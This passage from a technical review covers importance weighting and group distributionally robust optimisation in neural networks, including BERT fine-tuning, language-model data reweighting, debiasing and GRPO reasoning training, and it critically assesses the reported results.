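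The theory followed an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2018), *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, who trained a network to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear relationship to that number after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because it uses majority votes over nine starting points.

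Adding errors to 5% of the labels made little difference, since the network could still fit the wrong labels. Removing training examples from one class changed the predictions, as the theory would suggest, because it changes the set of points that determines the boundary. Reweighting the remaining examples did not correct the resulting imbalance.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the more heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas practitioners usually stop after three or four. An L2 penalty also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction depends on the penalty or the stopping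 time, and that no principle relates either to the density ratio.

### Group DRO with and without a perfect fit

The same problem affects DRO with named groups. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO by fine-tuning ResNet50, an image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. The smallest groups have 56 training examples in Waterbirds, 1,387 in CelebA and 1,521 in MultiNLI.

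The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | Group DRO, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
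| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both fit every group almost perfectly, and group DRO has little or no advantage on CelebA and MultiNLI. Low test accuracy in the worst group comes from poor generalisation. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit. ERM's training errors then fall mainly in the rare group, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Group DRO's average test accuracy was never more than 3 points below ERM's.

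Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the rare groups of both image datasets, so the gains required both regularisation and the robust objective. The regularisation also had to be strong. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient for ResNet50 from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

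Waterbirds is an exception to the pattern. Group DRO led by 17 points under standard training, although both methods fitted the training set perfectly. The theorem may not apply here, because perfect accuracy doesn't require zero loss and ResNet50 is not the very wide network the theorem assumes. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same network showed no gap on CelebA.

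Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on the test set than on the training set, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, the best value on the Waterbirds validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.04 to that of a group of 3,000. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 3 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%.

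A final comparison included upweighting, which samples every group equally often. All three methods could use penalties and early stopping, and the researchers kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
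| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Fixed weights therefore achieved most of the improvement on the image datasets. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and 1.5 times on CelebA, so only its lead on MultiNLI is clear. Upweighting seems to have emphasised the rare group too much there, at the expense of the others.

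These results depend on group labels, both for training and for choosing when to stop training. Zhai and colleagues cite two large benchmark studies from 2021 in which reweighting methods rarely did much better than ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping.

### A loss that keeps the weights relevant

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that reweighting has little effect on networks that fit all their training data because the usual losses have exponential tails, not because the networks are large. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m^α for large margins m. With α = 1, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, and this factor matters however large the margin becomes.

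For a linear classifier that separates the data, they prove that gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α among parameter vectors of length 1. Suppose two examples, after multiplication by their labels, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their margins are then the two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The maximum-margin classifier makes both 0.71. With α = 1 and weights of 1 and w, minimising 1/θ₁ + w/θ₂ gives θ₂/θ₁ = w^(1/3). A weight of 8 on the second example therefore makes its margin twice the first (0.89 and 0.45).

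Their main theorem concerns training data with τ times as many examples of one class as of the other, and a test distribution with equal classes. The density ratios would give rare examples τ times the weight of common ones, but the theorem uses weights of about τ³. The data have so many dimensions that different examples are nearly at right angles, as in the two-example case. Because of the cube root, a weight of τ³ then gives each rare example about τ times the margin of a common one, which compensates for the smaller number of rare examples. The test error falls towards zero as the sample grows, whereas the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 in the same setting.

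Such weights are no longer density ratios, so the change-of-measure identity does not justify them. They correct the algorithm's implicit bias instead of estimating a risk. Zhai and colleagues point out that the approach also works with weights that change during training. They add that multiplying a classifier's scores by a different factor for each class changes the final solution, but adding a constant for each class does not. The exponential formula above explains why, since adding a constant to the margin is equivalent to changing the weight.

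Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on neural networks, using CelebA and an imbalanced two-class version of the CIFAR-10 images. When both losses used weights, it consistently did better than cross-entropy, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory covers only linear classifiers, so the evidence for networks comes from these experiments.

### Robust classification can return the ordinary classifier

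DRO can also select the same classifier as ERM when the model doesn't fit its training data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for f-divergence sets when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst case over such a set depends only on the distribution of losses, which the error rate determines when the loss has only two possible values.

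If density ratios are capped at B, a classifier with a training error rate of e has a worst-case error rate of B · e, up to a maximum of 1. With B = 2, classifiers with error rates of 10% and 15% have worst-case rates of 20% and 30%, so the robust objective ranks them in the same order as ERM. Choosing a penalty or a stopping time by worst-case error also gives the same result as choosing by ordinary error, until the worst-case rates reach 100% and the classifiers tie.

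Training normally replaces the error rate with a smoother loss. For the logistic loss, cross-entropy and several others, Hu and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows P and can choose any function, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. For a restricted class of models with a single output, such as binary classifiers, any point where the gradient of the robust objective is zero is also a zero-gradient point for ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily reduce the error rate under a shift.

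A steeper loss can still help in practice, as KL-DRO did on the worst group of Michel and colleagues' film reviews, and the theorem for restricted models allows this. Hu and colleagues also note that their objection is weaker for regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss. For classification, they propose restricting the uncertainty set using knowledge of how the distribution can shift. With named groups, the robust objective can distinguish between two classifiers that have the same overall error rate but very different error rates in the worst group.

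### Language models whose training loss does not vanish

A language model's pre-training loss usually stays above zero because the same text can often continue in several ways. Reweighting different kinds of text can therefore change which errors the model makes. It may have less effect in fine-tuning, where a model can fit its training data almost perfectly, as BERT did on MultiNLI. The effect of reweighting thus depends on the stage of training as well as the type of model.

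Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, ran a small test in which they continued pre-training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, a large text collection, treating its domains as groups. The baseline, DoReMi, adjusts the share of each domain during training. The researchers changed only its update rule, using one that adds a KL penalty and extrapolates the domain weights from their recent changes. After 92.4 million tokens, the model trained with the new rule had a mean accuracy of 49.87% on 11 tasks, compared with 48.91% for DoReMi.

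About two-thirds of the improvement comes from a single task, BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. The average gain over the other ten tasks is 0.3 points. Both methods reweight the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether group DRO improves on fixed proportions. Cao and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. Their theorem guarantees a loss within a constant factor of a robust benchmark despite non-convexity, but it covers only a single artificial neuron.

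Another test used DRO to reduce social stereotypes. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, fine-tuned four BERT-type models to fill in missing words in 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. Their method, RobustDebias, sorts the sentences into groups using a small network that gives more weight to rarer demographic categories. It then trains on the highest losses in each group. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models preferred a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 means no preference.

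| Model | ERM | Group DRO | Same method without demographic weights | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.1 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| DistilBERT | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| ALBERT | 62.4 | 60.6 | 56.6 | 55.9 |

RobustDebias had the score closest to 50 for every model, but most of its improvement remains without the demographic weights. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per method, so the table doesn't show how much of each difference is due to chance. Their printed formula for group DRO multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, so the sum is the average loss of the batch, which is what ERM minimises. If their code follows the formula, the 6.5-point gap between ERM and group DRO on RoBERTa is random variation, and it is larger than several of the improvements in the table.

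The most direct test for current reasoning models uses reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem and receives a reward for correct ones. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and update the groups as the model improves.

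Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. It averages the losses over time and within each group, so that large groups don't dominate. Rollout-GDRO leaves the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes per problem, keeping the average at four. Gradient noise is lowest when the number of answers is proportional to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many. Despite its name, Rollout-GDRO reallocates computation and does not search for a worst distribution.

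Both methods trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of 5 to 7 points are large, although the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Rollout-GDRO achieves similar gains, so reweighting is not the only way to get them. The comparison also did not test a simpler rule for favouring difficult problems, so it can't show how much the robust objective contributes.

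A version of the zero-loss problem remains in GRPO. If all the answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, none has an above-average reward, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward gradient whatever its weight. With four answers, this happens 66% of the time for a problem that the model solves one time in ten. With eight answers, it happens 43% of the time, which is one reason why generating more answers can help when increasing the problem's weight has no effect.

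The loss that guides Prompt-GDRO's weights is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GRPO standardises the rewards for each problem to average zero, so the reward part of the printed loss cancels immediately after the model writes its answers, leaving only a penalty for moving away from the original model. Later updates on the same answers make the reward part non-zero, but it still isn't an error rate.

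The benchmark table measures average performance, whereas DRO is meant to protect the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a smaller test on the MATH dataset. In the worst group, a single answer was correct 33.9% of the time with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24.
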